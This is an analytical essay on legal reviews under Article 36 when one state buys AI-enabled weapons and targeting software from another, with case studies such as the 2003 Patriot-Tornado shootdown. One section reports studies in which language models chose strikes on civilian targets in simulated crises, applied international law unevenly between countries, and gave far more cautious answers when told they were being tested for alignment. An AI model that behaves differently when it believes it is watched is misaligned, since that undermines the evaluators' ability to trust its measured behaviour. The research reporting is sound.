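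### Doubt, civilian harm and silence

When an object scores below the threshold, the munition could fly on, return for another look from a different angle, or send the image to an operator. It could also attack the highest-scoring object in its search area, but then it would always have a target, even in an area that contains only farm traffic. B should ask what the munition does when its fuel is nearly gone and nothing has passed the threshold. Breaking off fits a presumption of civilian status, but accepting a lower score to avoid wasting the munition does not.

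Software that estimates civilian harm combines data on who is likely to be near the target with a model of the weapon's effects. The supplier chooses the population data and decides whether the estimate varies with the time of day and which people and objects count. A and B may disagree about whether some of them should count, such as a bomb-maker killed in his workshop.

The software may then compare its estimate with a cut-off. American forces have used one called the non-combatant casualty value, which is set as a number of expected civilian deaths from a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal on its past levels. In Iraq in 2003, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for urban strikes was reportedly 35.

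Those numbers reflected American policy in particular wars, and they determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. A strike with expected deaths below the cut-off could still be disproportionate. If A's software marks every such strike in green, B's officers may think green means lawful.

Finally, B needs to know what the system does if the operator doesn't respond. Some systems attack only after a person approves, and others attack unless a person objects in time. Both kinds can truthfully be described as having "human oversight", but if the radio link fails, only the second kind will attack. If the second kind also picks its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon system under the American definition.

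Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer coded radio queries. An air-defence system can treat a missing answer as no information or as evidence that the aircraft is hostile. In 2003, that choice contributed to the deaths of two British airmen.

### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defence missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator were killed. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

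The Patriot system identified hostile missiles by characteristics that included their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because the system's programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's normal descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

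Identification failed at both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF query during the mission.

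The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but did not focus on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew fired in self-defence and followed their rules of engagement, but the inquiry judged those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

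The American account emphasized a different cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, because the transponder fault explains why the Tornado did not answer, and the Patriot's criteria explain why the system classified a silent aircraft on a normal descent as a missile.

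British planners could have discovered much of this beforehand, if the US Army was willing to tell them. They had the published speeds and heights for returning to the base, which the Tornado's crew followed. They could have compared these with the Patriot's criteria to see whether the two overlapped. They could also have asked how the system treated a missing IFF reply, and whether each battery had loaded the current codes. The inquiry noted that aircraft might have taken a different route if the procedures had accounted for the batteries' positions and their missiles' range.

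Britain was responsible for the IFF transponder. Crews had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. The head of the RAF's Strike Command later recommended that crews check their IFF with a control authority after every take-off and have a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

Two days later a Patriot battery also locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy aircraft, SpaceNews reported. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, still considered the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". But it criticised the system's largely automatic operating protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks, according to MIT Technology Review. The designers had expected such attacks, but the forces in Kuwait were fighting a different kind of war. None of these problems involved a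 disagreement between British and American lawyers, so comparing legal positions alone would not have revealed them.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The Patriot's criteria described missiles rather than legal rules. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, attempted the harder task of writing legal rules into a weapon. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he defended the hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than people currently do. With US Army funding, his group built a simulated "ethical governor", a component that checks every proposed attack before the robot can carry it out.

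The governor holds prohibitions drawn from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and obligations drawn from the orders for a mission. It allows an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it. It then searches for the combination of weapon and release point that destroys the target with the least incidental harm. If it blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible. Two people must give permission to change the rules based on the law of war, but mission rules can change with each operation.

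In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack. The governor applies a rule described as a ban on attacking cultural property, but the rule's logical form blocks an attack on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. The logical form is stricter, and its effect depends on what distance counts as near. Somebody changed the rule while translating it, perhaps for good reasons. B's lawyer could find the change by reading one line, which would be impossible if the rule existed only as a pattern in a trained model.

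In another simulation, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The software allows this because a table pairs five levels of military necessity with four levels of collateral damage, and the convoy's level of necessity permits some harm. The designers said that the values in the table were hypothetical. A weapon used in combat would need actual values, and two allies could choose different ones without either misreading the treaty.

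The design also assumed that the robot's sensors would identify targets accurately and estimate their own uncertainty. The governor could not help if the sensors mistook a tractor for a tank. Deeks's proposal is more modest because it leaves the legal conclusion to a military lawyer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports that restraint, reporting the view of Australian commentators that code suits rules which spell out exactly what to do, while a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. On this view, code could apply a rule such as "do not attack these coordinates", but a person would have to decide whether an attack would cause excessive harm.

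### What language models propose

Armed forces are also trying out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence and draft plans. These models have no list of target categories that a lawyer could read, so researchers have to infer a model's tendencies from its proposals in tests.

In October 2025, Drinkall published a test of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, went through a crisis over 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The actions included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a port or a power facility. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe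 and the Middle East.

All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about one-third and Gemini-2.5 in about one-sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively, out of as many as 252 actions by the six nations together. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from about 17 in the early turns to 28 in the late ones, so a short trial could make a model look safer than it is.

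The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect some strikes on dual-use targets. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 chose 82% more of these strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, and LLaMA-3.1 chose 48% more in Eastern Europe. Legally, an object either is a military objective or is not, so dual-use is not a legal category. The strikes may have been lawful, but military staffs in Warsaw and Manila could get different advice about similar power stations.

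These rates do not predict how often a military system would propose an unlawful strike. Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and the models were public versions without military training. Drinkall also did not test human officers for comparison. But the models differed under identical conditions, and that matters to a buyer. A supplier that replaces one model with another may change how often the product proposes unlawful targets, even if the rest of the software stays the same.

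Newer models have done better on a different test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine models' recommendations complied with IHL in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and compressing them heavily to save memory reduced their scores to between 7.5% and 14.5%. A supplier that compresses a model to fit inside a drone could therefore unintentionally change how often it complies with IHL. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%.

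The commercial models also refused some questions, depending on the region. All three refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was comparable. A staff planning for the Middle East might therefore get no answer to the kind of question that the models answer in detail for the Caucasus.

These tests contain legal choices of their own. For WARBENCH, three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist, which language models then used to mark the answers. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklist and 71.1% without it. But a buyer whose lawyers would have written a different checklist cannot rely on the score.

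*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem more plainly. It put 519 multiple-choice questions to about 20 models, whose average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. The correct answers come from American sources on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the ethics rules for defence staff. For a question on how much force a unit may use in self-defence, the correct answer is that force may exceed the means and intensity of the hostile act, within limits. An option that calls for the lowest possible level of force counts as wrong, although it is closer to what European human rights law requires in policing. A high score therefore shows that a model knows American doctrine, which may not be what B wants to find out.

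Models can also apply the same legal standard unevenly. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts about violations of international law. The prompts in each pair were identical except that the two countries swapped roles. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on a 15-point scale. An officer who asks for a legal summary of an incident may therefore get a different answer depending on which country fired.

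Even a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that they were being "tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. It also changed the strongest influence on the ratings, which was the likelihood of success for 17 models without the sentence and civilian victims for 12 models with it. The experiment concerned decisions to go to war rather than targeting, but it gives B a reason to test models with prompts that look like everyday staff work.

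### The objection that people decide

A supplier may reply that its software contains no legal view, because people make the decisions. That is correct in law, because a threshold of 0.80 cannot break a treaty. Commanders have also always relied on other people's choices. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) accept that a system which only describes the situation can influence a decision, but point out that so can any information a person assesses.

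The reply is convincing when an officer has the original images, a reason for each proposed target and time to disagree, but much weaker when the officer has only a symbol and one minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did. The crew decided to fire, but the computer had already presented the Tornado as a missile. Even a careful officer also cannot review what the software leaves out, such as a person whom the display setting removed from the picture.

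In the 2020 Lieber Institute article, Deeks argues that building such software may move some legal decisions from the field to headquarters. Today, officers and military lawyers in the field usually judge which facts matter for a particular target or detainee. With software, officials have to make some of these judgments in advance, and the State and Justice Departments may want a say alongside the Pentagon. Deeks expects some resistance, since the armed forces may not want to put into numbers what they now judge by a flexible standard.

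Deeks also sees benefits: officials would have to agree on which facts matter, they could audit decisions more easily afterwards, and American diplomats could discuss controversial uses with allies in more depth. Those discussions would help B most if they took place before the engineers fixed the categories and labels. Everyone in the process Deeks describes works for the American government. They answer to the same laws and political leaders as an American commander who uses the result, but they had no duty to consider B's law, even though B's commander relies on them too.

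Hepworth and colleagues describe a style of command, common in Western forces, in which leaders state their intent and set the acceptable level of risk, and subordinates decide how to act within it. A default threshold also sets a level of risk. If B's commander does not know that the munition dives at 0.80, or what mix of vehicles the supplier assumed when choosing that number, an engineer in A has made part of the commander's decision about risk.

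## Reviewing the system under the buyer's own law

State B's lawyers now know where their law differs from A's, and they have a list of questions about the munition's categories, labels and thresholds. They must still decide whether B could lawfully use the munition, and for what, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Nearly every phrase in that one-sentence article affects a buyer.

### The wording of Article 36

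The duty arises "in the study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. A state that builds its own weapons goes through all four stages, and its lawyers can comment on the design as it takes shape. A buyer usually comes in at "acquisition". Citing an ICRC commentary, international law researcher Davit Khachatryan reports in the Lieber Institute's *Armenia’s Military Procurement from India and Article 36* (2026) that the drafters included "acquisition" to cover states that buy from abroad. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews likewise covers weapons that a state buys "off-the-shelf".

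The review applies to any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The ICRC treats a weapon as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have long used it. In practice, states have tended to focus on novel technology, which suggests a narrower reading. On that reading, a 155 mm howitzer needs no review, because the law on artillery has been settled for over a century. Khachatryan objects that an old weapon can raise new legal questions when it is connected to new targeting technology. B does not have to choose between the readings, because a munition that selects which lorries to attack is new under both.

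Targeting software that does not itself fire is a harder case. The ICRC advises officials who are unsure whether something is a weapon to ask the review authority. The UN expert group may have widened the review in September 2026, when it defined an autonomous weapon system as weapons and "technological components operating together". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. Those drafts would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count merely because it can send data to a weapon, and parties to the Protocol might then have to review it. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this. B would be safer reviewing its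 decision-support software too, since that software influences how B's forces use every weapon it recommends.

Article 36 requires the state to determine whether its "employment" of the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", but prescribes no procedure. Khachatryan reads it as requiring a competent authority to examine the question in good faith and reach a reasoned answer, so a government that assumes its purchase is lawful breaches the duty even if the assumption is correct. "Employment" means normal or expected use. Reviewers need not foresee every misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. But a yes or no will often not be enough, since a weapon that is lawful in a desert can be unlawful in a town.

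### Why B cannot adopt A's review

Article 36 refers to the Protocol and any other rule of international law "applicable to the High Contracting Party", so the reviewers ask whether their own state's use would be lawful. If A's lawyers approved a target category called "fuel infrastructure", they may have relied on the American view that oil sales sustain a war. B's lawyers would have to narrow the category or reject it.

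Even under the same law, the relevant facts may differ. A's reviewers would have considered the wars that A expects to fight, the enemy's likely countermeasures and A's own rules of engagement. Khachatryan concludes that the seller and the buyer have separate, different obligations, and that the buyer cannot pass its obligations to the seller, whatever checks the seller made before approving the export.

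B can still use the evidence in A's review papers, as long as B's own lawyers draw the legal conclusion. If A measured the warhead's blast radius, the figure holds for B as well, and so do the error rates if A tested in conditions like B's.

### A review of the munition, step by step

B should review the system before signing the contract, while it can still ask for changes or decline to buy. A concept note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the UN's disarmament office lists among the expert group's side events, identifies procurement as the phase when states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact (in UNODA, 2026).

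B's armed forces start by describing how they intend to use the munition, in enough detail for a lawyer to assess. "Attacking enemy vehicles" is too vague. They might write that artillery units will launch it at armoured vehicles and military trucks, up to 20 kilometres beyond the front line and for at most 30 minutes, along a border where farmers are still working. They should also mention that the enemy will probably jam the radio link.

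The lawyers then list the rules that bind B. They begin with treaties and customary rules on particular weapons, such as the bans on poison and blinding lasers. If none of these applies, as is likely for a camera-guided munition with an ordinary explosive warhead, they turn to the general rules. These forbid B to use a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, that its forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

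Some states also let their reviewers consider likely changes in the law, so that the state does not buy a weapon that a treaty is about to restrict. B's reviewers might consider the ICRC's August 2026 request to the expert group for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting all others to objects that are military objectives by nature. B could still use the munition against tanks under such a rule, but not against a civilian lorry that the enemy is using to carry shells.

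The ICRC recommends involving experts from several disciplines because the review has to cover military, technical, health and environmental factors. The reviewers also need evidence, so B would ask the supplier for a full technical description, the list of target categories, the labelling guide and the error rates for the intended area. If the supplier withholds some of this, the reviewers should approve only the uses for which they have enough evidence.

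B's reviewers can decide whether and where B's forces will foreseeably be able to use the munition lawfully, but they cannot decide in advance whether a future strike will be proportionate, because that depends on what is near the target on the day. On the emptied front line, about one in 72 of the vehicles the detector flagged was civilian, compared with two in seven in the town. The reviewers could reasonably approve the munition for the front line and rule out its use in the town.

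That approval needs conditions, which the ICRC advises states to write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. The conditions have to be ones that the people following them can apply. A battery commander cannot measure what share of the traffic is military, but can obey an order to launch only east of the river and only after the army has evacuated the villages. According to Khachatryan's earlier Lieber Institute article, *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025), American reviewers reportedly placed a similar restriction on a loitering munition, limiting it to open battlefields until its sensors could tell rifles from medical stretchers.

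B must also decide which changes will reopen the review. A move to a new theatre should reopen it, because the approval depends on the traffic where the system is used. A new payload, such as a warhead with a larger blast, should too, as should any new treaty that B joins. Software updates are harder to handle because they come often and can look like improvements.

Suppose 30% of the vehicles in the approved area are military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the detector flags 2,850 military and 140 civilian ones, so 95.3% of flagged vehicles are military and the munition meets a 95% standard. An update then raises the detection rate from 95% to 98% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. The detector now flags 2,940 military and 280 civilian vehicles, and the military share drops to 91.3%. The supplier can truthfully announce that the munition misses 60% fewer military vehicles, but the munition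 no longer meets the standard on which B based its approval.

Diplomats in the expert group disagreed about which updates should require review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system finds and engages targets, or on its expected effects. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United Kingdom preferred "material", a term more familiar to weapons reviewers. The chair adopted that word, but neither term gives an engineer a clear test. B could instead require notice of every change to the model, the target categories or the thresholds, and let its own reviewers decide which ones are material.

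### Fury in Europe

In a 2025 article, Khachatryan applies the duty to Fury (YFQ-44A), an uncrewed combat jet that European states might import from the American company Anduril. At the time, the US Air Force was evaluating it as a "loyal wingman" that would fly a few miles ahead of crewed fighters. Its software plans routes, classifies threats and can propose attacks.

The United States has already reviewed the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile that Fury could carry. Khachatryan argues that Fury still needs a new review because its software could change when and how it fires the missile. If so, an ally that has joined the Protocol would have to conduct its own review before buying the jet, even if American forces had flown it for years.

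A European reviewer would want to know what a person does before Fury attacks, but the article gives two incompatible descriptions. In one passage, the aircraft may attack unless a remote pilot or a commander in another cockpit vetoes it. In another, a person has to authorise the attack. The article calls both "on the loop". The first description would make Fury an autonomous weapon system under the US directive, and the second would probably make it semi-autonomous. The directive allows both kinds of weapon, so it does not settle which description is right.

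What the aircraft does when the pilot does not respond would affect whether Britain, for example, could use it as delivered. Khachatryan reports that British defence doctrine calls for a person to confirm an autonomous time-critical strike, so silence from the pilot would not be enough. A buyer should therefore obtain a written description of this behaviour from the US Air Force for each software version, because an update could change it without altering the airframe. Khachatryan also expects export controls and trade secrets to prevent reviewers from seeing some of the code, and warns that a single update could be delayed for weeks in a European office while lawyers trace its training data.

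### Armenia's purchases from India

Armenia, a party to Additional Protocol I, already buys weapons from India, which is not a party. A European state that bought Fury would be in a similar position. Armenia turned away from Russia after losing the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, and India supplied 43% of its arms imports in 2022–2024. Its orders include Pinaka rocket launchers, Akash air-defence missiles, howitzers, radars and anti-drone systems.

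Khachatryan's 2026 article reports that nobody has publicly documented a formal review procedure in Armenia, and calls this a gap in the country's compliance. The evidence does not quite support that conclusion, because Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and Armenian officials may have conducted some in private. The article's point that outsiders cannot check is better supported. Researchers track weapons deliveries in detail, but no comparable record shows whether the buyers reviewed the weapons.

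Some of the purchases would take much more work to review than others. A howitzer raises few new questions. The Pinaka fires rockets over an area, so Armenian reviewers would have to study the terrain along their own border and decide where firing it would be unsafe for civilians, which Indian reviewers had no reason to do. The Akash-NG, a newer missile that Armenia has ordered, was still in development in March 2026, and its full performance was not yet public.

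The review also depends on which treaties the buyer has joined. Neither country has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so Armenia may acquire rockets that scatter bomblets. It would still have to determine whether its forces could use them without breaking the Protocol's rules against indiscriminate attacks. A buyer that has joined the convention would end the review much sooner, because the convention prohibits it from acquiring such rockets.

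### How many states review, and whether all must

Fewer than twenty states have formal review procedures, according to Khachatryan's 2026 article. The Protocol has 174 parties, so at most about 11% of them have such procedures. The count may be old, because Khachatryan takes it from ICRC guidance and mentions no update of the ICRC's guide after 2016.

The figures for NATO are no more certain. Khachatryan's 2025 article states that fewer than half of the members conduct formal reviews, which would be at most 15 of 32, but elsewhere it seems to count most members as reviewing systematically. The United Kingdom assigns serving military lawyers to the reviews, and Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have similar arrangements.

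A state without a standing procedure can still comply by reviewing each purchase as it comes. The ICRC's model brings together defence ministry lawyers, foreign ministry officials and outside experts, so it doesn't depend on a domestic arms industry. Several small states that make no weapons have adopted versions of it.

States that never joined the Protocol may have no legal duty to review weapons. The ICRC argues that they do, because no state may use an unlawful weapon and a state acting responsibly therefore has to check a weapon before acquiring it. A sceptic can accept the ban on unlawful weapons but reply that it leaves each state free to choose how to comply. A rule of customary law also requires widespread practice by states that believe the law requires it, and there is little evidence of that belief.

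A customary duty to review weapons may be developing, but the case that one already binds every state is weak. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, but *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes this as a matter of policy. Many parties to the Protocol accept the duty but have no known review procedure. Ukraine's delegate pointed out this mismatch in September 2026 and called weapons review an "emerging standard" of international law. Two days later Turkey's delegate said, in another United Nations transcript, that Turkey did not accept the group's wording as settled custom.

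B has to conduct its review either way because it joined the Protocol, but the dispute affects what it can expect from A. If A follows American practice, its lawyers will have asked whether any rule bans the weapon, whether forces can use it in line with distinction and proportionality, and whether its safeguards keep foreseeable use within the law. B should ask for the papers from that review. The senior officials who approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 check compliance with American policy, so their approval is less useful to B. Because A treats the whole process as policy, a later government could shorten it without breaking a treaty.

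### Sharing the work

Khachatryan's 2025 article suggests that NATO could set up a common Article 36 unit, much as the alliance already issues a common airworthiness form for hardware. One team would gather the evidence on a system for every member, which would help small ministries most. But members' laws differ, for example over cluster munitions and how to treat doubt, so each government would still have to reach its own conclusion from the shared evidence. If the unit applied the strictest member's law to everyone, other members would probably ignore it.

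A seller could also include its review papers in the sale, or refuse to deliver until the buyer has documented its own review. Khachatryan raises both possibilities for India, and proposes that American export licences include annexes disclosing the code that allied reviewers need. The papers would save B time, but an understaffed ministry might be tempted to copy A's conclusion. Refusing delivery would put more pressure on the buyer, but a seller competing for a contract has little reason to lose it over a missing review. Some sellers will also resist disclosure. Turkey, for example, insisted in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

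Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that the review runs alongside development instead of starting when the product is ready. A company could consult the advisers when it wished. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a machine-learning model can take longer than building its successor. A review at the end may therefore examine an outdated version, and any defect it finds may affect every later version built on the same base.

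This is a good answer to the problem of speed, but it helps a foreign buyer less, because advisers from A's armed forces would know A's law best. A company could fully follow their advice on a fuel category and still produce something B cannot use. The advisers might also become attached to designs they had helped shape, so other people would have to carry out the formal review. B could try to place its own adviser, but a company would have little reason to admit one from a small customer.

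### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose the munition hits the lorry beside the farm building and kills three farm workers. The mistake does not by itself make the strike unlawful, because lawfulness depends on what the attackers could reasonably have known and done beforehand. But if B's reviewers had ruled out using the munition in that area and B's forces launched it there anyway, B would find it very hard to argue that they took all feasible precautions.

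B would then be responsible as a state and owe full reparation, whether or not anyone in B intended the deaths. If B had never reviewed the munition, that would be a separate breach of Article 36.

A could share responsibility if it helped B commit the violation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual test in 2001. A state that aids another is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper done it. The second condition protects A when B breaks a treaty that A never joined, but it would not protect A here, because customary law requires both states to take precautions to spare civilians. The first condition would be harder to meet. Knowing that munitions sometimes hit the wrong target would not be enough, and according to the Commission's commentary, the helper must also have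 meant to facilitate the act. The case against A would be much stronger if A kept sending munitions and updates after learning that B regularly launched them over inhabited villages.

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which A has joined, obliges states to respect the conventions and "ensure respect" for them. Khachatryan takes this to mean that a state can be responsible for transferring weapons that the recipient is likely to use unlawfully. The United States does not accept that the article creates duties concerning other states' conduct, so B's victims could not count on a seller that shares the US view to accept this responsibility.

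The Arms Trade Treaty is more specific. Under Article 6, a party may not approve an export if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for certain crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. Under Article 7, it must assess the risk of serious violations of IHL and refuse the export if that risk is overriding. *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026), from the campaign coalition Control Arms, describes recent discussions of how states apply these articles. Officials consider the recipient's past conduct, current conditions and likely developments, and may reassess, suspend or revoke an approval when they receive new information. Those later steps suit software because a supplier may deliver updates for years. But the United States is not a party to the treaty, and decision-support software sold on its own may fall outside the treaty's list of conventional arms.

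People can also be criminally liable, although intent may be hard to prove. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a radio link, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had selected a type of target, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that a court could find they intended those deaths. The opposing view is that those who deploy a weapon remain responsible for the precautions they took, however it behaves afterwards.

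A written review would narrow that disagreement. If it warned B's commander that two in seven flagged vehicles in the town would be civilian, the commander could hardly call the deaths unforeseeable. Prosecutors might still be unable to prove the intent that the Rome Statute normally requires, and might instead charge the commander under B's own law with disobeying orders or negligence.

The supplier's engineers are further from the strike. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, and it could convict an engineer of assisting a war crime only if the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who chose a threshold of 0.80 because it performed best in a test did not have that purpose. The position changes if the engineer is still adjusting the model during a war, because someone who tunes the munition for tomorrow's attack may know which village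 it will search. Many military AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from the supplier during use, according to SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), and armed forces that do not fully understand a system will rely on the supplier's advice.

Such work can also endanger the supplier's people and property. SIPRI notes that Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier in 2026, and that states now need to know when a company's staff or assets become lawful targets. An engineer who does a great deal to help one side fight could lose protection from attack sooner under the American view of direct participation than under the ICRC's.

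The law can also leave B as the only party held responsible. Suppose an update lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 and the supplier tells nobody. B installs the update without checking it, and the munition dives on the lorry, which scored 0.84. The commander believed the threshold was 0.90, the engineer meant no harm and A's government didn't know about the change. B may still have to compensate the families, because its officials should have checked the update. If the contract allows it, B could then try to recover the money from the supplier.

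### Reviews and transfers in the Geneva text

The Geneva conference of November 2026 did not change any of these duties. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block treaty negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group instead has two years, until the end of 2028, to draft an instrument.

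The group's December 2025 draft gives some idea of what the instrument may say about reviews. It stated that countries "should" conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt an autonomous weapon. The draft listed this among measures "in addition to their legal obligations". In a statement to the group, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for that phrase to be deleted. The draft also encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The British delegate saw particular value in that exchange as a way to build confidence in each other's standards.

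The paragraph on reviews apparently used "must" hours before the group adopted its report in September, since Turkey's delegate listed it among the paragraphs that used the word. The chair had also adjusted the wording to allow for states' different obligations, and Turkey stated that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. For B, the paragraph would repeat what Article 36 already requires. On Turkey's reading, it adds nothing for a state outside the Protocol.

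Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September the chair deleted what was then paragraph 34, which was almost certainly this clause, since Austria described it as dealing with manufacturing and Australia had mentioned its exceptions for countermeasures. In the United Nations transcript for that day, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

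Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia's delegate would have welcomed a passage on transfers and on the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the approved buyer. Even the deleted clause would have done little for B, because it concerned weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It would not have covered a munition that is lawful on an emptied front line but unlawful in a town. Nor did it require the seller to tell the buyer about the error rates or the next update.

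## Settling who controls the software after the sale

State B's approval of the munition covers one version of the software on one stretch of border. After delivery, three parties can still change what that software does or restrict its use. State A's government can attach conditions to the export licence and withhold later permissions. The supplier can set terms of use, train limits into the model and send updates. B can give its soldiers orders, adjust any settings it has access to and decline to install a new version. B owns the munitions, but it may not have access to the software's code, and it needs the other two parties to keep the software working.

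### Export licences and end-use conditions

A government that licenses an arms export usually makes the buyer promise to use the weapon only in agreed ways and not to pass it on without permission. Friendly states enforce these promises against each other. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine.

Under the American Arms Export Control Act, a buyer may use American weapons only for purposes such as self-defence and internal security, and needs the US government's consent before transferring them. In government-to-government sales, the United States may also cancel or suspend the contract if its national interest requires it. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which implement the act, cover software and technical data as well as hardware. Emailing a weapon's source code to B's lawyers is therefore an arms export, and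 the supplier needs a licence. An American engineer also needs authorisation to help B redefine a target category.

Export controls and trade secrets may each keep reviewers out of Fury's code. According to Khachatryan's Lieber Institute article, ITAR licensing keeps critical code inside encrypted modules, and Anduril closely guards its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). B needs permission from both A's government and the company, so a company's promise to show B the code is of little use until A has licensed it. Khachatryan expects allies to depend on licences that allow limited inspection, and on "feature flags", which turn functions on or off for a particular country. The article also suggests that Washington may find allies' software updates harder to police than physical parts. This would make a breach easier to hide, but B would still have no right to change the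 software.

### Who writes the F-35's mission data

The best-documented precedent is the F-35, an American fighter aircraft whose programme about twenty countries have joined. Each jet carries a mission data file. King's *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team* defines mission data as the information that allows aircraft and crew to sense, identify, locate and counter threats in the electromagnetic spectrum. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* quotes a description of the file as the jet's "electronic battle manual", which gives the aircraft's software the known characteristics of targets. Whoever writes the file therefore strongly influences what the pilot sees as hostile.

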